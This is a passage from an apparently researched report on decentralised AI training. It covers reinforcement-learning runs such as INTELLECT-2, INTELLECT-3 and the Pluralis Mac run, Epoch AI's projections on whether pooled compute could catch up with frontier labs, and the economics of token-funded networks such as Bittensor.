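The cycle is asynchronous. While the cluster learns from one batch, contributors generate the next with weights that are two or more updates old. In a run with short answers, contributors took about 22 minutes after each broadcast to supply a full batch, and the cluster took about as long to process one. In the main run, which had longer answers, these times were 29 and 21 minutes. The cluster may therefore have spent some time waiting, although Jaghouar and colleagues describe the overlap as nearly perfect.

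Old weights could in principle mislead training, because the attempts come from an earlier version of the model. When Prime Intellect tested this on a model of 1.5 billion parameters, rewards rose just as fast with weights up to four steps old as with fresh ones. But a household with a 100-megabit connection would need 83 minutes to download INTELLECT-2's weights. The cluster would complete nearly four steps in that time, so the household would start with weights almost as old as the oldest ones tested.

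The download matters less when rollouts take longer. In slides published by the National University of Singapore, Wei (2026) gives an example with a rollout window of 45 seconds. Sending new weights takes 1.3 seconds over datacenter links but 128 seconds over a 1-gigabit internet connection, so machines on the internet connection would spend more time downloading than generating. INTELLECT-2's contributors generated for much longer after each download. The trend towards models that reason at length therefore makes RL easier to distribute.

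### What the crowd added to QwQ-32B

INTELLECT-2's contributors supplied about 4.5 times as much compute as the central cluster, or four-fifths of the total. In the Pluralis-8B pretraining run, outside contributors probably did less than half of the work. Epoch AI gives two reasons for the high ratio in RL. Generating text is slow because the GPU spends most of its time fetching weights from memory, and more text has to be generated to replace groups of responses that are discarded for lacking useful scores.

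The ratio probably compares the GPUs' capacity, not the arithmetic they did. Learning from a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating it, so if the ratio compared arithmetic, contributors would have had to generate more than 13 rollouts for every one the cluster used.

Epoch AI puts the network at more than 800 nodes. Jaghouar and colleagues thank 18 contributors by name or online handle, and one handle, jackminong, matches the name of co-author Jack Min Ong. Both numbers can be right if some contributors ran many machines, but the node count is not a count of volunteers.

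According to the technical report, contributors could use consumer GPUs. But the weights take up 62 gigabytes and gaming cards have at most 32, so a home contributor would have needed at least two or three cards working together. The fastest contributors had full servers of H100s.

INTELLECT-2 was barely better than QwQ-32B, the model it started from, which Alibaba had trained centrally. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, QwQ-32B scored 76.6 and INTELLECT-2 scored 78.8, a difference of less than one of the competition's 30 problems. INTELLECT-2 gained 1.7 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, 0.5 on the science questions of GPQA and 0.1 on the 2025 AIME. It lost 1.9 points on a test of how well models follow instructions. It also did not learn to keep to a requested length, which was one of the aims.

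Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025) attributes the small gain to the starting model. Alibaba had already put QwQ-32B through extensive RL, which left little room for improvement, and Prime Intellect suggested that better base models or better training tasks would help. This is plausible, and QwQ-32B also became unstable sooner than a similar model in Prime Intellect's trials. But nobody ran the same training in a datacenter for comparison, so the result can't show whether distributing the work reduced the gain. The run does show that a crowd can do most of the computing for RL on a 32-billion-parameter model.

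### From SYNTHETIC-2 to a single cluster

Prime Intellect next used the crowd to generate data. Its *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) reports that 1,253 GPUs joined within three days and produced four million answers to reasoning problems. Some answers came from DeepSeek-R1-0528, a model so large that Prime Intellect split it between machines. The company wasn't updating a model, so it had no new weights to send out.

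Most of the GPUs were in datacenter servers. The network had 49 nodes with eight H200s each and 43 with eight H100s, or 736 GPUs, 59 per cent of the total. Their share of the computing power must have been much higher, because each is several times as fast as the RTX 3090 and 4090 gaming cards that also took part.

In the same July announcement, the company said its next step was another distributed RL run, which would show the method's promise "as a novel scaling paradigm". It also listed INTELLECT-3, a model for coding agents, among its next steps, but did not explicitly say that this would be the distributed run.

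INTELLECT-3, which appeared in November 2025, has 106 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active for any one token. Prime Intellect trained it in one place. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) reports two months of work on a cluster of 512 H200s with 400-gigabit-per-second links, whereas INTELLECT-1 used 112 GPUs at its peak.

Prime Intellect started with GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a pretrained model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It fine-tuned the model on worked examples, many written by DeepSeek-R1-0528, and then applied RL. Z.ai had made its own model, GLM-4.5-Air, from the same base, so comparing the two finished models shows how well each company did the later stages of training. The table also includes two larger open-weight models.

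| Test | INTELLECT-3 | GLM-4.5-Air | GLM-4.6 | DeepSeek v3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 90.8 | 84.6 | 92.0 | 88.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 88.0 | 82.0 | 90.3 | 84.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 69.3 | 61.5 | 73.0 | 71.6 |
| GPQA | 74.4 | 73.3 | 78.8 | 81.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14.6 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 17.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 81.9 | 73.9 | 83.1 | 84.6 |

INTELLECT-3 beat Z.ai's version on all six tests, by about 6 to 8 points on four of them. It beat GLM-4.6, which has over three times as many parameters, on only one, and GLM-4.6's score on that test came from a different evaluator.

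The crowd had at most a small part in this. Many of the programming problems for INTELLECT-3 came from SYNTHETIC-2, but Prime Intellect had collected or written them itself. Contributors had supplied answers and estimates of difficulty, and Senghaas and colleagues measured the difficulty again.

### Retreat or rehearsal

Senghaas and colleagues do not explain why they used one cluster, although parts of their method benefited from fast links. During fine-tuning, all 512 GPUs worked on a single model, and the slowest connection limited how quickly they could combine their results. In the RL stage, the team sent new weights to machines that were still generating an answer, so one answer could come from several versions of the model. Without these mid-answer updates, each step took more than twice as long.

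The RL stage could nevertheless have been spread out. It used 60 servers, 16 for training and 44 that generated rollouts independently of one another. The system accepted rollouts up to eight updates old. At 2 bytes per parameter, the weights come to 212 gigabytes, which would take 48 minutes to send at the speed INTELLECT-2 achieved. A step took about 25 minutes, so rollouts from distant datacenters would have been only a few updates old. A household downloading the weights at 100 megabits per second would have needed nearly five hours, or 11 steps, which is over the eight-update limit.

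Most home computers would also have had too little memory to take part. FriendliAI's *INTELLECT 3.1*, a hosting company's page about a later version with the same number of parameters, lists two H200s as suitable hardware just for running the model.

Epoch AI wrote in December 2025 that the success of the INTELLECT-3 run prepared the way for larger decentralised ones. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-3* traces the model's asynchronous training back to INTELLECT-2.

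The company's stated plans look more like a retreat from distributed training. After INTELLECT-2, it wanted to spread RL over much more compute by training several models separately and merging them. The plans it published with INTELLECT-3 cover AI agents, a wider range of training tasks and longer tasks, but don't mention distributed training. In the same announcement, it promised customers a hosted RL service, and selling tools and computing has since become a large business. Prime Intellect could return to distributed runs with much of the same software, but in late 2025 it gave no sign that it intended to.

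### Smaller runs by other groups

Covenant AI's network also tried RL, paying participants in cryptocurrency for their rollouts. templarresearch's post about it, *grail-v0*, includes a comparison run with fresh rollouts at every step, which INTELLECT-2 lacked. Both runs started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and used similar settings. The distributed run trained on rollouts up to eight steps old, yet its learning curve and final scores stayed close to those of the comparison run. This is encouraging, though only a single comparison on a very small model.

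The distributed run raised the model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 12.7 to 47.6. Part of that gain may have come from the model learning to present answers in the expected form. It scored only about 3 per cent on the training problems at first, even though it could already solve most school mathematics problems when shown a few examples, and it improved fastest at the start.

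Because participants were paid, some cheated by having a smaller model write the answer and using the correct model only to produce the fingerprints. Others put hints in the opening words. The fingerprints could not catch either trick, so the developers added a test of how likely the correct model would have been to choose each token.

The payment rule also favours large operators. A participant's reward is proportional to the fourth power of its output, so one that produces twice as many rollouts earns 16 times as much. The developers chose this rule to stop people from splitting one machine into many identities. The top participant produced more than 7,000 rollouts in each six-minute window, while a single A100, an older datacenter GPU, produced about 128 with the standard software. A network that pays this way will tend to end up with a few big suppliers.

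Erfan Miahi, who wrote that post, later led a run at Pluralis that came much closer to home computing. His *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes how 14 Macs in four countries, including his own MacBook, generated rollouts in July 2026 while one B200 did the training. The model, LFM2.5-8B-A1B from the American company Liquid AI, was trained to answer biomedical questions by searching a collection of research abstracts. Its accuracy on new questions rose from 29 to 63 per cent.

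The run also made the broadcast much smaller. The trainer stored each weight at high precision, but the Macs used rounded weights, each of which could take only 256 values within its group. An RL update usually changes a weight by about a millionth, too little to alter the rounded value. The trainer therefore sent only the rounded values that had changed, typically 0.55 per cent of them. This cut a typical update from 9 gigabytes to 82 megabytes, and the time to send it at 100 megabits per second from 12 minutes to seven seconds.

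If INTELLECT-3's weights compressed equally well, an update would be about 1 gigabyte, and an ordinary home connection could download it in under two minutes. Nobody has shown this level of compression for a model of that size.

Because of rounding, the Macs and the trainer no longer compute exactly the same probability for each token. Their probabilities differed by more than about 20 per cent for 6.5 per cent of tokens, twice as many as when both programs ran on one B200. This relative measure overstates some of the differences, since about a third of those tokens had probabilities less than 0.02 apart. For a rare token, probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.0015 differ by a factor of 15, but the gap hardly matters. Miahi therefore judged tokens by the absolute gap, which was above 0.2 for only 0.08 per cent of them. Training stayed stable, but without a matching datacenter run it is unclear whether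 the mismatch slowed learning.

Miahi writes that thousands of Macs could join such a run. However, 14 Macs already produced as much as one B200, a datacenter GPU, could use. At that ratio, 1,000 Macs would need about 70 B200s, which would have to be in a single cluster unless the software changes.

Gensyn's method, SAPO, has no central trainer. Each node trains its own model and shares its rollouts with the others. Because rollouts are text, the models can differ and no node has to broadcast weights. Gensyn reports about 94 per cent more cumulative reward than when the same models were trained alone. This gives owners of small models a good reason to cooperate, but SAPO produces many small models and does not pool the nodes' computing power to train a large one.

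### Who supplies the base model

Each of these efforts except SAPO improved a single shared model that another company had pretrained. Alibaba supplied two of these models, and Z.ai and Liquid AI one each. INTELLECT-3 started from Z.ai's model and also relied on answers from DeepSeek's model. It is therefore better evidence that outsiders can finish training competitive models than that they can "train models that compete in the big leagues", which is what Prime Intellect says it proves.

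Reinforcement learning on Covenant AI's network and Pluralis's Macs produced large gains on tasks that the starting models did badly. INTELLECT-2 improved very little on its starting model, QwQ-32B, in tasks for which Alibaba had already trained it. Crowdsourced training is therefore likely to help most with specialised skills that the original developer neglected, and least with general mathematics and programming, in which the leading labs invest heavily.

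To reach the frontier this way, a crowd would need an open base model already close to it, and would have to do the later training about as well as the frontier labs do. The base model's developer can do that training too, with a large cluster and a head start. INTELLECT-3 is the clearest case of an outsider beating the developer, but it was trained on a cluster of its own. Its success may owe more to the base model and the longer training than to the cluster's network, but there is still no example of a crowd doing the same.

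The arrangement also depends on a few companies continuing to give their models away. Miahi considers this fragile, noting that leading American labs restrict access by region and that China is considering limits on its most sought-after models. If the releases stopped, a crowd could keep improving the models it had already downloaded, but it would have to pretrain any successor itself.

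## Whether enough computing power could be gathered

Pretraining a frontier model would take at least a thousand times as much compute as any pooled training run has used. Epoch AI's December 2025 review is the most complete attempt to work out whether a crowd could gather that much.

Epoch's review starts from the two growth rates that Brukhman quoted, about 20-fold a year for the largest pooled runs and fivefold for frontier runs. Epoch derived the 20-fold rate from a 600,000-fold increase since 2020. If both trends held, pooled runs would catch up in five and a half years. To find limits to this growth, Epoch compared pooled training with the largest volunteer computing project, the Bitcoin network and the world's stock of AI chips. It concluded that pooled networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger, but were unlikely to gather enough compute for a frontier run this decade.

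### How long catching up would take

Suppose the largest frontier run is G times the size of the largest pooled run, and that pooled runs grow by a factor of a each year and frontier runs by a factor of b. After t years the gap is G × (b/a)ᵗ. It closes when this equals 1, so the catch-up time in years is

T = ln G / ln(a/b)

At growth rates of 20-fold a year for pooled runs and fivefold for frontier runs, a 1,000-fold gap would close in about 5 years (ln 1,000 / ln 4, or 6.9 / 1.39). If pooled runs grew only tenfold a year, catching up would take about 10 years (6.9 / 0.69). If they grew fivefold, like frontier runs, the gap would never close.

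Epoch's figure of five and a half years corresponds to a gap of about 2,000-fold, twice the gap it states for training runs. This matters little, because the catch-up time, T, depends only on the logarithm of the gap. Either way, pooled runs would catch up after 2029. Elsewhere, Epoch AI gives a range of four- to sixfold for the frontier's yearly growth, and even at the low end, pooled runs would not catch up until 2030. The loss of quality from using many nodes would add to the delay. If a pooled run needed six times the compute for the same result, as Epoch projected for 10,000 nodes, catching up would take another 1.3 years.

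The 20-fold growth rate is much less certain. Growth of 600,000-fold is 20-fold a year if it took about four years and five months, but 14-fold a year if it took five years. The growth also began from almost nothing. Dividing the top of Epoch's range for pooled runs, 6 × 10²³ FLOP, by 600,000 gives 10¹⁸ FLOP, which one H100 could do in about 40 minutes. A project of that size can grow a hundredfold by adding a few servers, whereas the same growth from today's level would take thousands of servers.

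More recent growth has been slower. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, which finished about a year earlier, so the record grew roughly sevenfold a year. Covenant-72B ran for about twice as long and did about four times as much arithmetic per second. Developers rarely train for over six months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, because by then the hardware and methods risk being out of date. Covenant-72B took about three months, so extending a run to that limit would only about double the compute.

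Growth in frontier labs' computing power could slow too. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power kept growing a third faster than the stock, their combined share would rise from about 20 per cent to 80 per cent within five years. After that, their computing power could grow only as fast as chip production, unless spending on AI, already near $1 trillion a year, rose much faster.

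The table shows how many years catching up would take at several growth rates. The 10,000-fold gap is roughly the current one, if frontier training runs have stayed on trend since Grok 4.

| Yearly growth of pooled runs | 1,000-fold gap, frontier growing 5× | 10,000-fold gap, frontier growing 5× | 10,000-fold gap, frontier growing 3× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20× | 5.0 | 6.6 | 4.9 |
| 10× | 10.0 | 13.3 | 7.6 |
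| 7× | 20.5 | 27.4 | 10.9 |
| 5× | never | never | 18.0 |

Pooled training would benefit a lot if frontier labs slowed down, especially if pooled runs grew less than 20-fold a year. But the slowdown would come from a shortage of chips, and pooled networks would compete for the same chips.

### What happened in 2026

Almost a year has passed since the projection. Starting from 6 × 10²³ FLOP, 20-fold growth would produce a run of about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2026. The largest known pooled pretraining run is still Covenant-72B, which did most or all of its training in 2025. It used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, 25 times less than the projected figure. Pluralis-8B, the best-documented run that began in 2026, used nearly 400 times less.

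One bad year doesn't disprove a long-term trend, since records come in jumps and a developer may have a large unannounced run under way. But to be back on trend by the end of 2027, pooled training would need a run of 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 500 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B. If pooled runs instead resumed growing 20-fold a year, starting from the present 10,000-fold gap with frontier runs, they would catch up in mid-2033, about two years later than Epoch's trends implied.

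The missing run would not have needed exotic technology. About 3,500 H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed could do 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, and renting them at $2.50 per GPU-hour would cost about $21 million. A network like Covenant-72B's would need about 320 nodes with eight B200s each, compared with the 17 nodes that contributed in an average round. The software would need changes to keep each node's downloads manageable at that size. The more obvious shortage is of people willing to supply the machines or pay for them.

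Meanwhile, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Epoch's 2025 review used Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, at 3 × 10²⁰ useful operations a second, as its example of a frontier datacenter. By Epoch's estimate, the largest site in late November 2026 was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s. Under the same assumption that training uses 30 per cent of the rated speed, Colossus 2 could do nearly 9 × 10²⁰ useful operations a second.

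The review estimated that the largest active pooled network, Covenant AI's Templar, was about 1/300 as fast as the Atlanta site. The run's published settings imply a figure closer to 1/3,500, and Epoch's own upper limits also suggest that the review overstated Templar's speed tenfold. On the corrected figure, Colossus 2 is about 10,000 times as fast as Templar was. According to the review, existing networks could grow 30-fold before reaching Folding@home's peak speed. That is correct for a network running at 9 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, but one running at 9 × 10¹⁷ could grow less than threefold.

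### A crowd the size of Folding@home's

Folding@home reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at its peak, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time. Over 100 days that comes to

2.43 × 10¹⁸ × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

which is more than 40 times the compute of Covenant-72B. Epoch compares it with the compute of GPT-4 and Llama 3, so a crowd of this size could have trained a leading model in 2023 or early 2024. It is about 1/25 of what Grok 4 used, and nearly 300 times less than a frontier run would use at the end of 2026 if the trend has held.

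The calculation assumes that the network could stay at its peak for 100 days and put all that power into useful training. In the Pluralis-8B run, where machines had to wait for one another, GPUs did useful arithmetic at only 24 per cent of their rated speed. If the Folding@home figure is a rated speed and the same loss applied, the total would be about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still ten times the compute of Covenant-72B.

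In another respect the estimate is too low, because it describes the computers people owned in 2020 and graphics cards have improved a lot since then. Training also uses low-precision arithmetic, which recent cards do several times faster than ordinary arithmetic. A crowd of the same size today could therefore do more than the estimate suggests, perhaps enough to offset the losses from slow connections.

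It is harder to judge whether so many people would join. Folding@home did not pay its volunteers, and it set its record during the Covid pandemic, when it was studying the virus and many people were at home looking for a way to help. Training a language model is a less obvious cause to volunteer for, particularly if a company expects to profit from it. The numbers so far are far smaller, with Pluralis receiving at most 612 applications in 2026. But Pluralis had few places and required unusual hardware, so that figure is a poor guide to how many people would join a well-publicised run with easier requirements.

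### Money on the scale of Bitcoin

The limit could be much higher, judging by the Bitcoin network. Epoch valued the network's equipment at about $30 billion, based on its speed of 943 exahashes a second (an exahash is 10¹⁸ of the guesses miners make) and the mining company IREN's building cost of $30 million per exahash. It calculated that the same money would build an AI datacenter of about one gigawatt, which could do 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a training run.

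This estimate has held up well. Colossus 2 had 1.112 million H100-equivalents in August 2026 and had cost $35.8 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. At that price, $30 billion would buy about 930,000 H100-equivalents. Running at 30 per cent of their rated speed, they could do nearly 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, not far below the 6 × 10²⁷ that the trend implies for a frontier run in December 2026. A pooled network would pay more for each chip than SpaceXAI, and slow connections would reduce quality somewhat, but an investment of Bitcoin's size would bring the network close to the frontier.

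Nearly all of that money would have to be new. By IREN's figures, about $18 billion of the $30 billion is for mining machines, which can't train a model. The other $11 billion or so is for buildings and power connections, which are a large resource despite their lower dollar value. At the efficiency IREN assumes, the Bitcoin network draws about 14 gigawatts, nearly as much as the 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment at the 99 AI datacenters that Epoch AI tracks. Filling mining sites that have this much power with AI chips would cost more than $500 billion at Colossus 2's prices. The sites' owners could also lease them to a frontier lab just as easily as to a pooled project.

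The comparison also assumes that a training network could pay people the way Bitcoin does. Bitcoin's software creates new coins and awards them to miners, who can sell them at once. Anyone can check a miner's work with little computation, and one miner's reward doesn't depend on whether the others produced anything useful. A training network can issue a coin too, as Bittensor does, but it has to determine whether each contribution improved the model. The coin will also keep its value only if buyers expect the network to earn money or have some other reason to hold it. Bitcoin shows that a token can finance a huge amount of hardware, but Bitcoin doesn't need customers for its computing.

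Thirty billion dollars, the value of all Bitcoin's equipment, is also less impressive next to AI labs' spending than it used to be. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At that rate, it spends $30 billion about every nine months. Colossus 2 is expected to have cost $58 billion by early 2027.

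From these two comparisons, Epoch concluded that pooled runs could use 50 to 5,000 times as much compute as they do now, and that growth could therefore continue at its current rate for three to six years. The estimate of three to six years doesn't follow, because at 20-fold a year, runs grow 50-fold in 1.3 years and 5,000-fold in 2.8 years. It would be about right for growth of fourfold a year, the rate at which the gap to the frontier was supposed to shrink, so Epoch may have used the wrong rate.

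The correction strengthens Epoch's main conclusion. If pooled runs had grown 20-fold a year from December 2025, they would have reached Bitcoin's scale in the autumn of 2028. By then, a 1,000-fold gap would have shrunk to about 20-fold, and closing the rest would have required a network larger than anything in Epoch's comparison except the world's total stock of chips.

### The world's stock of AI chips

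That stock is by far the largest of the three reference classes. Epoch AI put it at 15.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025 and noted that the biggest datacenters held less than 2 per cent of it. *AI Chip Sales*, its database behind such estimates, counts dedicated AI chips from the largest designers by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. It includes delivered chips that aren't running yet and doesn't subtract retired ones.

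Epoch later estimated that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with about 16 million in operation if installation takes three months. The stock tripled in 2025, so roughly 13 million of those were sold that year. The computing power sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. At that rate, 2026 sales would be about 33 million, bringing the total above 50 million by the end of the year, with perhaps 40 million in operation.

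Two other figures are roughly consistent with this. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the year, which would give 52 million H100-equivalents if that refers to the whole stock. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, 86 tracked datacenters held 44 per cent of the world's AI compute in September. The 99 sites now in the database would hold about 17 million H100-equivalents if all were as efficient as the five largest. If they still account for 44 per cent, the world has about 39 million in operation. The total is probably somewhat lower, because older sites are less efficient and the larger database should cover a larger share.

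Matching Colossus 2 would therefore take 3 or 4 per cent of the world's AI chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38 per cent of the operating stock, by the central estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That left about 10 million for everyone else.

But chips that the top labs don't use are rarely idle. They are used to recommend videos, choose advertisements, run open-weight models for customers, and train systems for biology, robotics and image generation. Epoch's review says that a significant fraction of the world's AI compute "could be idle for long periods" but gives no measurement.

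The best available evidence on how many chips sit idle is electricity use. The datacenters Epoch tracks draw on average 60 to 80 per cent of the power they could, because of idle time and maintenance. If a fifth of 40 million H100-equivalents were idle, that would be 8 million, more than five times the size of Colossus 2. Even a tenth of that would make a very large pooled network. This calculation is the most favourable to the advocates, but power use is an imperfect measure of idleness, because a busy chip often draws less than its maximum. Cloud companies also need some spare machines to replace broken ones and handle sudden demand.

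The owners of the hardware would also have to agree to its use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google and Meta train frontier models themselves, while Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle run large datacenters for Anthropic or OpenAI. They have little reason to give spare capacity to a rival model, though they might sell it.

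Epoch reported in May 2026 that the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30 per cent that year, and Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for AI-generated text appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. High prices encourage owners to rent out chips that would otherwise sit unused, which leaves fewer for a project that hopes to get them free or at a discount. If the shortage ended and prices fell, pooled training would become cheaper, but so would renting an ordinary cluster.

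The amount of computing power needed is also rising. When Epoch AI introduced its datacenter database, it calculated that the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents if trends held. Gathering that many chips from outside the five companies would mean persuading the owners of a substantial share of the remaining hardware to contribute, including cloud companies that have already signed contracts with the labs.

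### Do home PCs outweigh a leading lab?

Epoch's count of AI chips leaves out gaming cards, which some advocates believe have more computing power in total than any company has. The technology writer Brian Roemmele made a comparison of this kind in a June 2026 post, putting a lab's computing power at 1.25 to 2.5 exaFLOPS (one exaFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations a second). But a lab with one to two million H100s has 1,000 to 2,000 exaFLOPS in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Roemmele's figure is about a thousandth of that, an error large enough to invalidate his comparison.

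The claim looks stronger with realistic speeds than it does in the post. A mid-range gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 4060 does about 30 trillion operations a second in the mode normally used for training, so about 80,000 of them would supply 2.5 exaFLOPS. The world certainly has far more gaming cards than that. If 100 million of them were as fast as an RTX 4060, together they would do 3 × 10²¹ operations a second, as much as 3 million H100s.

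At the end of 2025, that would have been well above Epoch's estimates of 1.19 million H100-equivalents for Anthropic and 1.74 million for OpenAI. The world's home PCs may therefore have had more raw computing power than any one lab. That may no longer be true, since OpenAI would end 2026 with about 7 million H100-equivalents if its capacity quadrupled again that year, as Epoch expected in May.

Few of those PCs could join a training run like the existing ones. Pluralis required 24 gigabytes of memory, and an RTX 4060 has only 8. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes and does about 165 trillion operations a second, but it is expensive and only a small minority of players own one.

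Suppose 100,000 owners of an RTX 4090 joined a run, each for eight hours a day, and their cards did useful work at 24 per cent of their rated speed, as in the Pluralis-8B network. The calculation is

100,000 × 1.65 × 10¹⁴ × 1/3 × 0.24 ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second

and in 100 days the crowd would do about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is half of the estimate based on Folding@home and more than 20 times the compute of Covenant-72B. At half a kilowatt per PC and 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, each participant would use about $60 worth of electricity, so repaying everyone would cost only $6 million.

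A crowd of this kind could train a far better open model than any pooled run has produced. But it would be about 300 times as large as the 330 nodes that contributed to Pluralis-8B, and its machines would switch on and off every day. No experiment shows that training would stay efficient under those conditions. To reach the 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP that a frontier run would use in December 2026 if the trend holds, the project would need more than 50 million people with such cards.

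## Who pays for open models: the companies' record and the centrally trained alternative

No developer has tried to gather a crowd of that size. Of the three companies that trained the largest pooled models, Prime Intellect now earns its money from computing and training tools, Nous Research is better known for its fine-tuned Hermes models, and Covenant AI has left the network it trained on. Their choices are indirect evidence about whether pooled training is profitable.

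### Prime Intellect and Nous Research

Prime Intellect's blog titles show that the company changed direction after July 2025. From April 2024 to July 2025, 11 of 17 posts had a word such as "distributed", "globally" or "collaboratively" in the title. None of the next 17 posts, published up to early June 2026, had such a word in the title. Most of these were about AI agents, tasks for reinforcement learning, or Lab, a hosted service for customers who want to train their own models.

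The company also raised $130 million from investors led by Radical Ventures and including the venture arms of Nvidia, Intel and Dell. In the announcement, Prime Intellect reported annualised revenue of over $100 million and promised "ever-larger compute clusters", but did not mention pooling the public's computers. It still objects to a handful of labs controlling AI, but its remedy now is reinforcement learning, which lets other companies train models on their own products. Its main example is Ramp, a finance company that trained a 35-billion-parameter model on Lab and found that the model beat Anthropic's Claude Opus at searching spreadsheets.

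Prime Intellect also sells access to models that other labs made. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) describes how more than 2,000 AI agents rewrote one of the company's programs. The agents used over 200 billion tokens from GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that Z.ai trained and Prime Intellect hosts.

Nous Research still used pooled computing in its main product line, training one version of Hermes 4.3 on Psyche. But that was fine-tuning, and Consilience remains its only large pretraining run. Both companies joined Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition in June 2026. Nemotron is Nvidia's own family of open models, and the coalition's stated aim is to advance open models at the frontier.

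Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3 on one cluster, even though it had written software for pooled training, completed INTELLECT-1 and built a marketplace for computing power. Few companies were better placed to use pooled training if it had been clearly cheaper, so this choice counts against Brukhman's claim that pooled runs cost less. It is weak evidence about whether pooled runs can work, because a company can drop a working method when something else makes more money. Prime Intellect's customers want models trained on their private data, and have no reason to send that data to strangers' machines.

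### Covenant AI and its subnet

Bittensor has many subnets, each a competition for newly issued TAO, the blockchain's currency. Covenant AI ran three of them, including Templar, or Subnet 3, where it trained Covenant-72B. The Block reported that when Covenant AI left Bittensor, its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of suspending token payments to the company's subnets and selling tokens to pressure it. The suspension cut off the team's income, according to Unchained's *Covenant AI calls Bittensor decentralization theatre, exits network as TAO falls 15%*. Steeves did not answer the accusations directly, but wrote that the subnets would now run "headless".

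Dare promised to continue pooled training elsewhere and to announce new projects soon. No later run by Covenant AI appears to have followed.

Bittensor's miners, who supply its computing power, restarted all three subnets from Covenant AI's public code, according to *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), a post by the blockchain services company BlockEden.xyz. This is an advantage of open software, but Subnet 3 soon stopped doing pooled training. Steeves replaced Templar with his own system, Teutonic, which started on 13 April, four days after Covenant AI announced its departure.

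TAO Daily's *Teutonic is live* explains that each miner on Teutonic tries to train a better version of the current best model, the "king". Validators compare the two models on 10,000 samples of text. If the challenger has the lower loss, it becomes king, and its owner receives all the subnet's new tokens until another model beats it.

TAO Daily's *Teutonic SN3 is cooking a 24B looped transformer* points out that miners can use any hardware, whereas Templar required identical machines. However, each miner trains alone, so no one can enter a model larger than a single miner can afford to train. The miners' computing power adds up only in that each new king builds on the last. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* reports 2,163 contests over 70 days and 203 new kings, so more than nine in ten challenges contributed nothing to the final model.

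Steeves had promised a model with 1 trillion parameters, which the subnet planned to train in May. The competition ended in August with a model of 10 billion, a hundredth of that size. The next planned model would have 110 billion parameters, but the starting file greyAll published in *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* contained only random weights.

Another Bittensor team, Chutes, trained a 176-billion-parameter model in May across four nodes connected by the internet, according to Victor in *Bittensor This Week*. The model is more than twice the size of Covenant-72B, but the run was a demonstration of the method, and training a model of that size briefly takes far less computing power than training it to a useful standard.

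### Why contributors need a return

Training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but once its weights are public, anyone can copy them for free. Prime Intellect, for example, hosts GLM-5.3 and can charge for running it, although Z.ai paid to develop it. Long and colleagues argue that large volunteer projects are uneconomic because people who can download a model have no need to pay those who trained it.

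Bittensor pays contributors in new tokens. Contributors must sell some of these for ordinary money to cover electricity or rent, so the funding comes from people who buy TAO, whether or not anyone uses the model. Since Covenant-72B was free to download, TAO's buyers were betting on the network's future and had no claim on income from the model.

Tokens can raise a lot of money while buyers are hopeful. BlockEden.xyz puts the peak market value of Templar's own token at more than $1.5 billion, about 70 times the estimated $21 million cost of renting enough H100s for a run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The network could not have spent close to that amount, because selling tokens in bulk lowers their price. The Block reported that TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours of Covenant AI's announcement. The drop reduced the value of everyone's TAO earnings by about 15 per cent, for reasons unrelated to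 their work.

Payments can also attract hardware without producing a large model. When Gensyn opened its paid network in April 2026, it reported capacity equal to more than 5,000 H100s, according to BlockEden.xyz. If all of that capacity were used to train one model for 100 days, at the 24 per cent efficiency of the Pluralis-8B run, it would provide about 10²⁵ FLOP, over 20 times the compute used for Covenant-72B. But Gensyn offers the machines for many separate jobs, and there is no sign that anyone has combined them for a single training run of that size.

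### Models that no participant can copy

Long and colleagues want contributors to earn money from the model itself. Their unextractable models exist only inside the network, so the network can charge for access and share the income with contributors.

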